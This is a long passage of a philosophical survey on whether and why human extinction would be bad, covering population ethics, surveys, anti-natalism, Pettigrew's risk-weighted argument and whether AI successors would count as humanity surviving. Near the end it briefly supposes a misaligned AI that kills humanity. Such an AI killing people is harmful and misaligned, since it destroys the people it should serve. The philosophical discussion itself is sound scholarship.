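2. Start with a trillion slightly good lives and make them slightly bad one at a time. At some point, survival stops being better than extinction.
3. If only the sum of welfare matters, this happens when exactly half the lives are bad and the sum is zero.
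4. Suppose someone who believes in humanity's own value says that one more bad life is already too many. Then that value seems to be worth no more than the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one, which is hardly anything.
5. Suppose instead that humanity's value can outweigh some net misery. Then survival remains better for longer, but there seems to be no principled way to say when it stops. If humanity is worth 100 billion, it stops at 550 billion bad lives, but why not at 540 or 600 billion?

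Some people may think humanity's survival would be better than extinction even if every life fell just short of being worth living. They face the same problem if we imagine more miserable lives, unless they think humanity should continue however terrible its members' lives are.

A defender might say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Parfit called this *imprecise equality*. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein wouldn't have made him the greater one. Similarly, there might be a wide range of cases in which neither survival nor extinction is better. But Fanciullo replies that this range must end somewhere too. It could end when no good lives are left, but it is hard to believe that one slightly good life in a trillion makes that much difference.

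The charge of arbitrariness seems weak to me only in the sense that it proves too much.

Almost anyone who cares about two things has trouble saying exactly how to weigh them. A parent who values both a child's safety and her freedom can't say exactly how tall a tree has to be before it's too dangerous to climb, but doesn't conclude that freedom is worthless. Fanciullo admits that humanity may have value beyond welfare even if we can't tell how much, but he thinks we should be suspicious of this extra value because the view that counts only welfare gives clear answers. That argument won't persuade people like Bennett, who already reject the welfare-only view because it treats the happiness of possible people as a reason to create them.

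The conflict itself is more troubling. If humanity is worth as much as 100 billion good lives, the survivors should found the cities even if 525 billion people will have bad lives and only 475 billion will have good ones. The net misery would equal 50 billion bad lives, and only the continuation of the species would justify it.

### Making the value conditional

Frick suggests that if our descendants' lives would not be worth living, the reason to preserve humanity would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled". These are different views. If misery outweighs humanity's value, that value can still justify accepting a smaller amount of misery, but if misery cancels it, no value is left to justify accepting any.

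Fanciullo has since developed the second possibility. His later paper, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), distinguishes *outright* value views from *conditional* ones and argues that many conditional views escape the recent objections entirely. A simple conditional view is that humanity has its extra value only if the sum of its members' welfare is not negative. If that value is 100 billion and extinction counts as zero, the underground cities come out as follows:

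| Good lives | Bad lives | Welfare alone | With outright value | With conditional value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0 | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| 500 billion | 500 billion | 0 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 499 billion | 501 billion | −2 billion | 98 billion | −2 billion |
| 450 billion | 550 billion | −100 billion | 0 | −100 billion |
| 0 | 1 trillion | −1 trillion | −900 billion | −1 trillion |

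On the conditional view, survival is never better than extinction when the sum of welfare is negative. Step 4 also fails on this view, because if humanity's value disappears once the sum turns negative, we can't infer from our judgment about that case how large the value is when the sum is positive.

The disadvantage is that humanity's value can disappear suddenly. When the good and bad lives balance exactly, survival is worth 100 billion, but if just one good life becomes slightly bad, all of that value is lost. Another version would let humanity's value rise gradually, from nothing when the balance is zero to its full amount when nearly everyone flourishes. This would also help with Clifton's comparison, because humanity would have much more value of its own in the utopia than in the police state. This version would still need to define flourishing and specify how quickly the value rises,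 and Fanciullo thinks conditional views still face a challenge.

People who think that a life's happiness is no reason to create it may need another condition, because they may not want good lives to cancel out bad ones. They could require, for example, that nearly everyone's life be worth living.

### How large is the loss?

These arguments don't establish how much humanity's survival is worth. We can try to measure it by asking what we would give up for it. Suppose one disease is about to kill a billion people and another is about to make everyone infertile, and we can stop only one. Suppose also that the last generation would live long and contented lives, which leaves out the despair that Scheffler describes. Anyone who would stop the disease that causes infertility values humanity's survival at least as much as a billion lives.

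Parfit's second step would have to be worth more than 8.1 billion lives to be larger than his first. We would then have to let 98% of the people now alive die to prevent a painless and contented end to the species. Few people would accept that, and the comparison with art doesn't support it. We would be appalled if a museum guard rescued a Rembrandt from a fire and left a visitor to die. Defenders can reply that humanity is worth far more than any painting, but then they need another reason to think it is worth that much.

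A smaller value still affects priorities, though not by much. In the earlier choice between fighting malaria and preventing nuclear war, someone who counts only the living would favor preventing war if its risk were above 1.2%. That threshold falls to about 1.1% if humanity's survival is worth another billion lives, and to 0.6% if it is worth 8.3 billion.

In Frick's argument, the loss of humanity's final value does not depend directly on how many people would have lived, so it is the same whether extinction prevents 83 billion lives or 500 trillion. How long humanity would have lasted may matter, though. Handfield points out in *A good exit* that extinction can only be delayed, because the universe will eventually become too cold and dark for life. If every century of survival adds the same amount of value, losing ten million years is ten thousand times as bad as losing a thousand, and the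 loss could be enormous. If extra centuries add nothing, humanity's final value is the same in every possible history, and Lenman seems to be right that the date of extinction makes no difference to the world.

Someone who follows Cohen can reject this choice, because she has reason to preserve a valuable thing that exists now and isn't trying to maximize a total over all of history. But she then has no figure to compare with the deaths from malaria.

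If extinction is bad because it leaves humanity's business unfinished, the loss depends on how much remains to be done. A larger population might finish sooner, but once the work is complete, more people or more time would add nothing. Knutzen is inclined to think that the lost welfare of future people also counts. If it counts as much as the total view implies, the value of humanity itself hardly affects the result. Even if that value equalled everything that people now alive would lose, the missing future lives would count for about 90,000 times as much on Sagan's figures.

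## Do people who would never exist count?

The future lives that extinction would prevent can outweigh the deaths of people now alive only if people who would never exist count. In everyday life we rarely treat them that way. When a couple decides not to have a third child, hardly anyone thinks the world has lost something because that child would have been happy.

### Neutrality and the asymmetry

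The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in 1973 when he wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The slogan grew out of his work on utilitarianism, which seems to imply that we should have more children if they would be happy. Narveson (1967) had already objected in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* that people who don't exist are not a special kind of people, so nobody is waiting to be born who will miss out if we decide not to have a child.

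*Neutrality* is the claim that adding a happy person to the world does not in itself make it better or worse. On this view, a new child's effects on others count, such as delighting her grandparents or adding to the competition for housing, but the goodness of her own life doesn't. Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, considers whether we think this only because the world is already full. He points out that people who already exist use up resources too, yet we work hard to keep them alive. He concludes that we care about existing people and have no natural interest in there being more.

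Much practical reasoning depends on this intuition. When economists estimate the value of a safer road, they count the drivers it will save but not the children and grandchildren those drivers will later have, although these descendants will eventually outnumber them. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, says he shares the intuition but thinks we have to give it up.

Few people are neutral about creating a child who would suffer terribly. In *Problems of Population Theory*, McMahan (1981) used the term *the asymmetry* for two claims together: we have strong reason not to create miserable people, but no reason to create people just because they would be happy. He noticed that Narveson had trouble explaining it. If conceiving a child neither benefits nor harms the child, we have no reason to create happy children, but we also have no reason, for the child's sake, to avoid creating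 miserable ones. If it can do both, it's unclear why only the harm should matter. McMahan suggested that Narveson was also assuming that an act is worse for people only if someone exists, now or later, for whom it is worse. As on Bennett's view, a miserable child could complain about being created, but if we don't create a happy child, there is no child to complain.

Extinction is then just a very large drop in the number of people, so someone who doesn't mind about the third child seems to have no reason to mind if nobody ever has another child. But many people who find neutrality attractive also think extinction would be terrible, and not only because of the deaths.

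### Broome's three outcomes

Broome thinks neutrality fails even in cases that don't involve extinction. On the natural reading, neutrality is the view that a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as the same world without her. Suppose a couple could have a daughter who would enjoy 30 good years, or 60 if they took more care, and nobody else would be affected. On this view, both worlds are exactly as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other. But the world where she gets 60 years is plainly better, because it is better for her and the same for everyone else.

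Neutrality could instead mean that the world with the extra person is neither better nor worse, without being exactly as good, much as Parfit thought of Einstein's genius and Bach's. Broome answers with three outcomes. With figures for the good years in each life, they might look like this:

| Outcome | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Never exists |
| B | 80 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 60 |

1. B adds the woman to A and changes nothing else. If adding her is neutral, B is not worse than A.
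2. C is better than B. The same two people exist in both, but C has a higher total and a more equal distribution.
3. So C is not worse than A. If it were, B would be even worse than A, which contradicts step 1.
4. But C differs from A in only two ways. The man loses 20 years, which is bad, and the woman exists, which is neutral. Something bad plus something neutral should be bad, so C should be worse than A.

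If we accept the first three steps, the woman's existence has cancelled out the man's loss, even though her existence was supposed to have no weight. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out good and bad things. He worries about how it would affect our judgment of climate change. In a pessimistic scenario he cites, climate change will be killing about 7 million people a year by 2100. It will also change how many people ever live, probably by a large number, and greedy neutrality could cancel out the badness of the deaths. We would then have to conclude that climate change is probably not bad, which Broome thinks is absurd.

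The same thing can happen with extinction. Suppose that adding a life is neutral if it contains between 20 and 70 good years, and that one outcome is better than another only if it is better on every critical-level view with a threshold in that range. Killing everyone tonight would take 332 billion good years from people now alive. If humanity survived, each later person with 60 good years would count as +40 at a threshold of 20 but as −10 at a threshold of 70. If there would be more than about 33 billion of these people, survival is no longer better at every threshold, so extinction isn't worse than survival. Adopting neutrality therefore doesn't let someone ignore future people and concentrate on the 8.3 billion deaths, because adding enough future people can stop those deaths from making extinction worse.

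The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defends neutrality in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), replying to Broome's criticisms and suggesting that the intuition survives if we interpret it correctly. The philosopher Melinda Roberts instead restricts the intuition in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025). On her view, adding a happy person is guaranteed to be neutral only if no available alternative would be better still for that person. In the table, B gives the woman 30 years when C would have given her 60, so step 1 no longer follows. A drawback is that our comparison of A with B can then depend on whether C is available, which is odd if we are asking how good A and B are.

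Broome also sees a way to save part of the intuition by treating it as a claim about duty. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by not having one. On this view, nobody would be obliged to have children to keep humanity going. But this wouldn't support an equivalence view, since the end of humanity could still be a terrible outcome.

### The infertility pill

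McMahan (2025) reasons in the opposite direction, from the badness of extinction to the importance of people who would never exist. According to the abstract of his lecture *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation*, extinction would frustrate the interests of the living and perhaps of the dead, but if it is as bad as many people think, the main reason must be the vast number of good lives that would never be lived. We would then have a moral reason to create people because their lives would be good, contrary to the asymmetry.

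Roberts examines an earlier paper in which McMahan uses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A pill makes everyone now alive as well off as possible but leaves them unable to have children, so they become the last generation. Roberts adds figures for how well off each person would be:

| | Many people don't take the pill | Everyone takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 | 10 |
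| Many later people | 10 | Never exist |

The figures already include everything that affects the living, so we should not count the grief of childlessness or the despair that Scheffler describes separately. Everyone who exists in the right-hand column is better off than they would be in the left-hand one. McMahan still thinks that taking the pill makes things worse, and he infers that the explanation must refer to the people who never exist. This inference is a little too quick, because Frick could say that the loss is humanity itself. If we treat the figures as amounts of welfare, the pill gives 8.3 billion people 2 more units each, or 16.6 billion in total. On the total view, the pill therefore makes the outcome worse if it prevents more than 1.66 billion later lives.

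Roberts accepts three claims that McMahan needs:

1. People who might exist matter for their own sake, not only because their happiness would add to a total.
2. They matter even in outcomes where they never exist.
3. Coming into existence with a good life is a benefit to the person who has that life.

Anyone who rejects the second claim holds that only people who exist at some time matter. McMahan (2024) points out in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* that we would then have no reason not to create a child who would spend decades in agony, because if we don't create her, she never exists and so doesn't matter. Roberts and McMahan differ slightly over the third claim. Roberts thinks existence can be better for a person than never existing. McMahan denies this because there would be nobody for whom never existing was worse, and says instead that existence can be a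 "noncomparative" benefit.

Roberts thus concedes much more than Finneron-Burns, whose contractualism gives people who never exist no say. Even so, she argues, McMahan needs a fourth claim: a loss to a person has roughly the same moral significance in any outcome as a loss of the same size to that person in any other outcome, *whether or not she exists there*. She thinks he hasn't established this, because it conflicts with what she calls the *loss distinction thesis*:

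*A person's loss in an outcome counts against that outcome only if the person exists, at some time, in that outcome.*

If everyone takes the pill, each missing person loses a life worth 10. Roberts agrees that this is a loss and that the person matters, but she doesn't count the loss against that outcome, because the person doesn't exist in it. If people refuse the pill, those now alive lose 2 each, and their losses count because they exist in that outcome. So on her view, the world in which everyone takes the pill is not worse.

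Roberts doesn't think the distinction is arbitrary. She argues that our parents didn't have to create us, but once they decided to, they owed us a decent life. Similarly, she says, if you are holding a kitten and abandon it to some horror, you can't make up for this by arranging for another kitten to be born and live happily.

But McMahan doesn't need to treat the two kinds of loss as equal. In his 2024 article, he holds that the reason to create a happy person is weaker than the reason to give an equal benefit to someone who will exist anyway. Suppose a missing person's loss counts for only a hundredth as much as the same loss to someone alive. The pill then makes things worse if it prevents more than 166 billion lives. If it prevents Sagan's 500 trillion, it makes things worse even if each loss counts for only one three-hundred-thousandth as much, so the size of the discount matters much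 less than whether we give missing lives any weight at all.

Roberts thinks the happy lives of people who would never exist should have no moral weight. If twenty such lives could balance one ruined life, you could make up for letting a two-year-old's life go from excellent to worthless by having twenty happy children. Requiring thirty or forty children instead doesn't make this more acceptable. McMahan could say that we have especially strong reasons not to harm people, but enough happy people would still outweigh those reasons unless some of them can't be outweighed at all.

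He acknowledges a related dilemma in the paper that Roberts discusses. If the reason to create happy people is weak, extinction is less bad than many of us believe, but if it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. The first half seems less serious than he suggests, because a reason much too weak to oblige a couple to have a child could still be enormous when multiplied by 500 trillion. But Roberts's example of the two-year-old should make us suspicious of this multiplication.

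### Happy and miserable children

McMahan's *parity argument* tries to show that the asymmetry is unstable. Nearly everyone agrees that the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to create her. We take her interests into account even though she doesn't exist when we decide, and never will if we decide against creating her. If we can do that for a miserable child, we should be able to do it for a happy one. In *Adding Happy People*, the philosopher Theron Pummer goes further and says we have about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

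Roberts replies that the two cases differ in where the loss occurs. A miserable child's loss occurs in the outcome where she exists, so it counts against that outcome, whereas a happy child's loss occurs in the outcome where she doesn't exist, so it doesn't count. This loss distinction thesis shows that the asymmetry is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubted that we can ignore happy children who never exist, since it is a more general version of the same claim. Roberts is right that McMahan can't simply assume the thesis is false, but he can equally object to her assuming it is true.

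Another of McMahan's examples resembles the case of the woman whose infection will clear up by spring, but it is harder for the loss distinction thesis. Any child a woman conceives now would have almost no sense of smell. Six weeks of medication would cure the condition, but she and her partner don't wait, and most of us think they should have. On the loss distinction thesis, the child they have now has lost nothing, because that child could never have had a normal sense of smell. The child they would have had later has lost a whole life, but that loss doesn't count because it occurs in an outcome where the child never exists. So, on this thesis, no loss to either child counts against the couple's choice. McMahan had raised the same problem for Narveson in 1981.

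McMahan can explain why the couple should have waited, because he thinks we have more reason to create a person if that person's life would be better. But he admits that his view also has an awkward implication here. Suppose the child conceived now would have 55 good years and the later child 60. Most people feel strongly that the couple should choose the later child over the earlier one, but see little or no reason for them to have a child at all. On McMahan's view, the reason to have a child should be the stronger of the two, because having the later child instead of nobody adds 60 good years, while having her instead of the earlier child adds only 5.

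### A planet with some miserable people

In McMahan's other argument against the asymmetry, we could populate a distant planet with a very large number of people. It is statistically certain that most of them would have good lives and a few would have lives not worth living. If the good lives give us no reason to populate the planet, we have only the bad ones to consider, and we must leave it empty.

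Suppose populating a planet would create a million people, 990,000 with a welfare of 10 and 10,000 with a welfare of −10. Their total welfare would be 9.8 million, but if only misery counts, the total is −100,000. The same argument applies to Earth. If one in a hundred of Sagan's 500 trillion future people would be miserable, extinction would prevent five trillion miserable lives, about 600 for every person now alive. Someone who starts from the modest view that nobody has to have children therefore seems to end up favoring extinction.

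Roberts agrees that it must be permissible to populate the planet, but she tries to explain this without letting one person's happiness make up for another's misery. She looks at the choice from the point of view of each person who might live there. With these figures, each has a 99% chance of a good life and a 1% chance of a bad one, for an expected welfare of 9.8. She compares this to a gamble with your child's life. If the child will otherwise have a lifetime welfare of zero, it seems permissible to do something that will very probably give her a wonderful life but might give her a terrible one.

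Roberts's explanation works only if nobody knows who will be miserable. Suppose the 10,000 unlucky people would all be born in one valley with poisoned soil, and we couldn't settle the rest of the planet without settling the valley. Each of them would face a certainty of −10, so the explanation would no longer apply, even though the numbers of happy and miserable people would be the same. Some will think this is the right result, because we would knowingly be sacrificing a particular group. But then whether we may populate the planet depends on how much we know about who will suffer there.

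Roberts also accepts that the populated planet would be a worse outcome than the empty one, even though we may choose it. This is a serious problem for anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing extinction by comparing outcomes, because it seems to imply that a future with even a few miserable people is worse than a painless end to the species, however many others flourish. Mogensen has argued that the asymmetry, properly understood, doesn't support anti-natalism. McMahan avoids the problem more simply by holding that happy lives can outweigh miserable ones, although misery counts for more. With the figures above, populating the planet is worthwhile unless misery counts more than 99 times as much as an equal amount of happiness.

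### How people judge

These arguments all depend on what "most of us" think, so Schubert, Caviola and Faber's survey in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) is relevant. They gave Parfit's comparison to members of the public, but had the smaller catastrophe kill 80% of the population instead of 99%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% and one that kills everyone. Most put them in that order, and those who did then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between the second and third.

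In the basic version, only 50 of 213 British participants did so. Others read one of four variations. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. The last described that future as very long and better than today "in every conceivable way". The researchers ran all five versions again in the United States, and two of them with Oxford students. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad:

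| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Reminder of the future | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The American result for sterility fell just short of statistical significance. People who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause answered very differently. Of the 28 who ranked the basic outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

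Schubert and his colleagues think that most people focus on the victims and overlook the long-term consequences. This fits the results for zebras and sterility, where the immediate harm is less vivid. But the other 77% of British participants, who chose the first difference, need not hold an equivalence view, and the same is true of people who choose it in Parfit's original comparison. In the study's version, where the catastrophe kills 80% of people instead of 99%, participants could think that being extinct is as bad as four billion deaths, on top of the deaths it involves, and still choose the first difference.

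The large shift in the last version is also hard to interpret. If people were strictly neutral about future happiness, a better future for people not yet born shouldn't have changed their answers. But that version's description of extinction also included the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, so participants may have been thinking of humanity's achievements and not of the missing people. A better test would ask participants to compare two equally long futures with equally rich cultures, one with ten times as many happy people as the other. Those who care only that humanity continues should be indifferent between the two.

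Later surveys suggest that this distinction matters. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether extinction in the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither, though they didn't repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. In each of three samples, 66% to 70% called extinction bad and 21% to 27% called it neither. In the earlier study, which offered only "bad" and "not bad", 78% of Americans had called it bad. The reasons Americans in the later study endorsed most strongly for why extinction would be bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die.

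The Americans also thought, at the median, that the chance of extinction this century would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. They put the actual chance at 5%. Giving no weight to future people wouldn't by itself explain such a high threshold, because a 30% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to about 2.5 billion expected deaths. In a separate experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply probabilities by consequences had almost no effect on the threshold or people's priorities.

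Surveys can't settle whether people who would never exist count, but they do affect how much either side can appeal to common opinion. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral midpoint and roughly what Narveson would expect. Only a minority at first judged extinction uniquely bad, the judgment McMahan wants to explain, but a majority did when they pictured a wonderful future. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to judge it uniquely bad, and Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree if they thought about it carefully. That may be true, although McMahan and Roberts still disagree after careful thought.

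## Would the lost future have been good, and could AI carry it on?

Even if people who would never exist matter morally, their absence is a loss only if their lives would have been good on balance. The loss may also be much smaller if AI systems with good lives took our place.

Mogensen recounts that Parfit, in the last book he published in his lifetime, returned to the question of whether the happiness still to come will outweigh the suffering. Parfit leaned towards yes because our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen comments that "might" falls far short of "will". In a worldwide survey Mogensen cites, about 84% of people described themselves as very happy or quite happy. The philosopher David Benatar thinks people overrate their own lives, but his main argument would apply even if they didn't.

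### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He compares a world where a person exists with one where that person never does:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| **Pleasure** | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

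The right-hand column is the controversial one. Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, never existing avoids the harm of pain without the lost pleasure counting against it. He concludes that a life with any pain in it is worse than no life at all, however much joy it contains, and that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people".

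The table is appealing partly because it would explain the asymmetry between creating happy and miserable children. But Mogensen finds a flaw in the argument even if every cell is right. Imagine a life in two halves. In the first version, each half contains mild pleasure worth 1 and no pain. Benatar says we should be indifferent between this version and never existing. In the second version, the first half is blissful, worth 5, and the second is slightly painful, worth −1. The second version seems better, because the bliss more than makes up for the pain. But if it is better than the first version, which is no worse than never existing, then it can't be worse than never existing either, even though it contains pain. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that pain at one time is ever worth going through for greater happiness at another.

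According to Mogensen, Benatar wrongly assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad. Broome's three outcomes have already cast doubt on this, since the woman's supposedly neutral existence cancelled out the man's lost years.

The same reasoning applies to two people instead of two halves of a life. Someone who is neutral about adding happy people shouldn't object to adding two people with a welfare of 1 each. Adding one person with 5 and another with −1 seems better than adding those two, so it isn't worse than adding nobody. The asymmetry about happy and miserable children therefore doesn't show that extinction would be better just because some future people will be miserable. But if adding happy people is neutral, it can also cancel out good things. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may therefore be unable to say that survival is better than extinction, even if humanity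 has final value and everyone in the future is happy.

### Suffering that happiness can't outweigh

Pessimism about the future is usually more about severe suffering than mild pain. Many people think that enough suffering outweighs any happiness, which could mean two things. On a weak reading, for any given amount of happiness, some amount of suffering would outweigh it. A total utilitarian can agree with that and still expect a wonderful future. On a strong reading, some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness could make up for it. Suppose a million lives of unrelieved agony would be that terrible. Sagan's 500 trillion future people would include that many if just one in 500 million had such a life, and extinction would then be better no matter how well everyone else lived.

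The philosopher Simon Knutsson has written about what people may do if they think continued existence would be worse than extinction. Knutsson (2022) lists possible reasons for this view, including the horrors that some people suffer and the harm that humans do to other beings. The reason he finds most appealing is concern for those who are, or would be, very badly off.

An old objection is that this concern would justify killing everyone. In 1958 the philosopher Ninian Smart imagined a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little if they go on living, so someone whose only aim is to minimize suffering should apparently use it. Mogensen points out that this doesn't quite follow unless the weapon also destroys the animals, which would otherwise go on suffering. But few philosophers now hold such a simple view, and most people who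 would welcome extinction reject killing. Someone can believe the world would be better if a miser's fortune went to the poor without believing that anyone may murder him for it. Benatar's argument is about starting lives and gives no reason to end one that has already begun.

Knutsson sets aside killing and forced sterilization and defends only ordinary acts, such as arguing that governments should spend less on colonizing space or deflecting asteroids and more on preventing the violence that people suffer today. Not everyone with pro-extinction views is so moderate. He also cites a website that calls for activists to sabotage asteroid defence.

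### Animals, excellence and hedging

Whether the lost future would have been good may depend more on animals than on people. The philosopher Todd May has argued that human extinction might be desirable because we torment so many animals. American farms produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. If each lived for about six weeks, they lived around a billion years in total. If those years were as bad as human years are good, they would cancel out about an eighth of the good in a year of life for all 8.3 billion people. But experts disagree even about whether these chickens' lives are bad. Mogensen quotes one writer who says they have the most wretched lives of any farm animal, and two economists who found no large-scale suffering on chicken farms.

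Our effect on wild animals is even harder to judge. Populations of land vertebrates have fallen by an average of 28% in forty years. If wild animals' lives are slightly good, this decline is a loss on the total view. The animals that would flourish without us could then, in principle, together be worth more than we are. If their lives are mostly hunger, disease and early death, the decline is a gain. On a critical-level view with a high enough threshold, it is a gain even if their lives are slightly good, because short, simple lives fall below it. Mogensen finds it astonishing that emptying the planet of animals might then no longer count against us.

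Parfit expected people who care most about human achievement to regret extinction, but Mogensen is less sure. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped making films in 1980, after *The Godfather* and *Apocalypse Now*. If average excellence is what matters, a long, comfortable and mediocre future could similarly make humanity's record worse. This argument seems more plausible for one director's career than for a species, since people born later would have no reason to give up their own work to protect our average.

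We could respond to this disagreement by giving each theory some weight. Someone equally confident in the total view and in a critical-level view with a threshold of 20 good years would act roughly as if the threshold were 10. Mogensen notes that such hedging tends to make us more pessimistic, because some philosophers defend a positive threshold and others defend zero, but he knows of no plausible theory of this type with a negative one. A threshold of 10 changes little if future people have 60 good years each, since each life then counts as 50. The threshold matters much more if most future lives would be short or poor.

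Handfield argues that impartial reasons to prolong the species will probably become, in time, reasons to end it sooner. He thinks our descendants may then face a tragic conflict between those reasons and their own attachments.

### Pettigrew's gamble

A total utilitarian may expect the future to be good and still worry about the small chance that it will be terrible. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that this worry should lead total utilitarians to prefer extinction if they are even moderately averse to risk.

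He introduces the idea with a birdwatcher, Sheila. At one nature reserve, she is certain to see 49 new species. At another, she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second trip offers 50 species on average, so under standard decision theory she should take it if each new species gives her equal pleasure. Yet choosing the 49 seems reasonable. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows this by giving extra weight to worse outcomes. Sheila starts with the worst possible result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a number smaller than her probability *p* of getting at least that much. If she uses *p*², the second trip is worth 0 + 100 × 0.5², or 25, so she prefers the first, which is worth 49.

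We can apply the same method to humanity. Suppose survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0.

- *Expected value of survival:* 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, so survival is better.
- *Risk-weighted value of survival:* −100 + 200 × 0.7² = −2, so extinction is better.

Pettigrew gives a one in 100,000 chance to a billion years of extraordinary happiness and a one in 10 million chance to a billion years of equally intense misery. He gives extinction within a century a 1% chance and assigns nearly all the remaining probability to a mediocre future. Someone who uses *p*^1.5, and so values Sheila's gamble at about 35 birds, gives the happy future the weight of a one in 32 million chance and the miserable one the weight of a one in 7 million chance. The misery therefore counts nearly five times as much as the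 happiness, even though the happy future is 100 times as likely. Pettigrew concludes that she should donate to an imaginary Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful end to humanity, rather than to a fund that tries to secure a long and happy future.

He then argues that people who don't mind risk should do the same. Suppose eight hikers are roped together and the leader must decide, without asking the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that we should give extra weight to the more cautious people when our choices could seriously harm others. Since most groups are fairly cautious, we should then be cautious on behalf of future generations. He doesn't say that we should hasten extinction. Many readers will take his conclusion as proof that one of the assumptions is wrong,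 and he takes no position on whether they are right.

### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) replied to Pettigrew in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, which appeared in the same issue of *The Monist* as the final version of his paper. They think the hikers' case is more simply explained by the principle that we shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. If we always had to favour cautious attitudes, it would be wrong to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, so Pettigrew has to restrict his principle to cases of harm.

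Future people raise a further problem, because our choices affect who will exist and how they will feel about risk. Suppose a woman can have a timid child in her turbulent twenties, who would have equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, or wait until her thirties and have a bold child, who is certain to have a satisfactory life. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk will favour the choice she didn't make, since the timid child's favours waiting and the bold child's favours not waiting.

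Their most useful objection, which applies even if we should be very cautious, is that someone who fears a miserable future can try to make it less miserable. In Pettigrew's model, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 but lowers the chance of the long miserable future by only about one in a trillion. Whatever our attitude to risk, it would be better to lower that chance by the same amount with a donation that made permanent totalitarianism less likely, because this would leave humanity with a better future instead of none. Trying to hasten extinction might also backfire. Voluntary extinction would need everyone's cooperation, which even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement doesn't expect, and other methods could make a miserable future more likely.

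In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen also objects to the claim that we must be cautious on behalf of future people. In his survey, he adds that Pettigrew is wrong to treat extinction as the safe option. We have little idea what a misaligned AI would do after killing us, whereas we know something about human values.

Extinction is also unsafe because we don't know how much happiness or suffering exists elsewhere in the universe. Mogensen shows why this matters with a small example. Someone who uses *p*² prefers a certain gain of 2 to equal chances of gaining 1 or 4, since the gamble is worth only 1.75 to her. Now suppose she will also receive 0, 5 or 10 units from elsewhere, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Her total is then worth 5.4 to her with the certain gain and 5.57 with the gamble, so she should gamble. She faces uncertainty either way, so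 the gamble's extra risk matters less.

In Pettigrew's model, extinction is better than survival once the exponent on *p* is above about 1.38. But if, as Mogensen supposes, there is a 20% chance of vast happiness elsewhere and a 20% chance of equally vast suffering, survival is better even with an exponent of 21. Anyone who accepts Buchak's theory and the total view has to consider distant aliens when weighing our reasons to preserve humanity, strange as that is. Pettigrew's argument therefore gives total utilitarians a strong reason to work on the quality of the future, and a much weaker one to want extinction.

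### When does replacement count as extinction?

Extinction usually means an Earth without any civilization, but an AI system that killed or outlived us might build one of its own. Torres distinguishes *terminal* extinction, in which our species disappears for good, from *final* extinction, in which it disappears without leaving any successors.

Whether either case counts as the extinction of *humanity* depends on what that word means, as Finneron-Burns shows. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosopher Toby Ord uses the word for human beings, but says that it should also cover any new kinds of moral agents we bring into existence, because what he values is our ability to respond to moral reasons. Finneron-Burns herself thinks humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. These definitions give different answers if AI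 replaces us:

| What "humanity" means | Conscious AI with a moral sense replaces us | Unconscious AI replaces us |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Extinct | Extinct |
| Humans and any successors of comparable moral status | Survives | Extinct, if moral status requires consciousness |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | Survives | Survives |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Extinct | Extinct |

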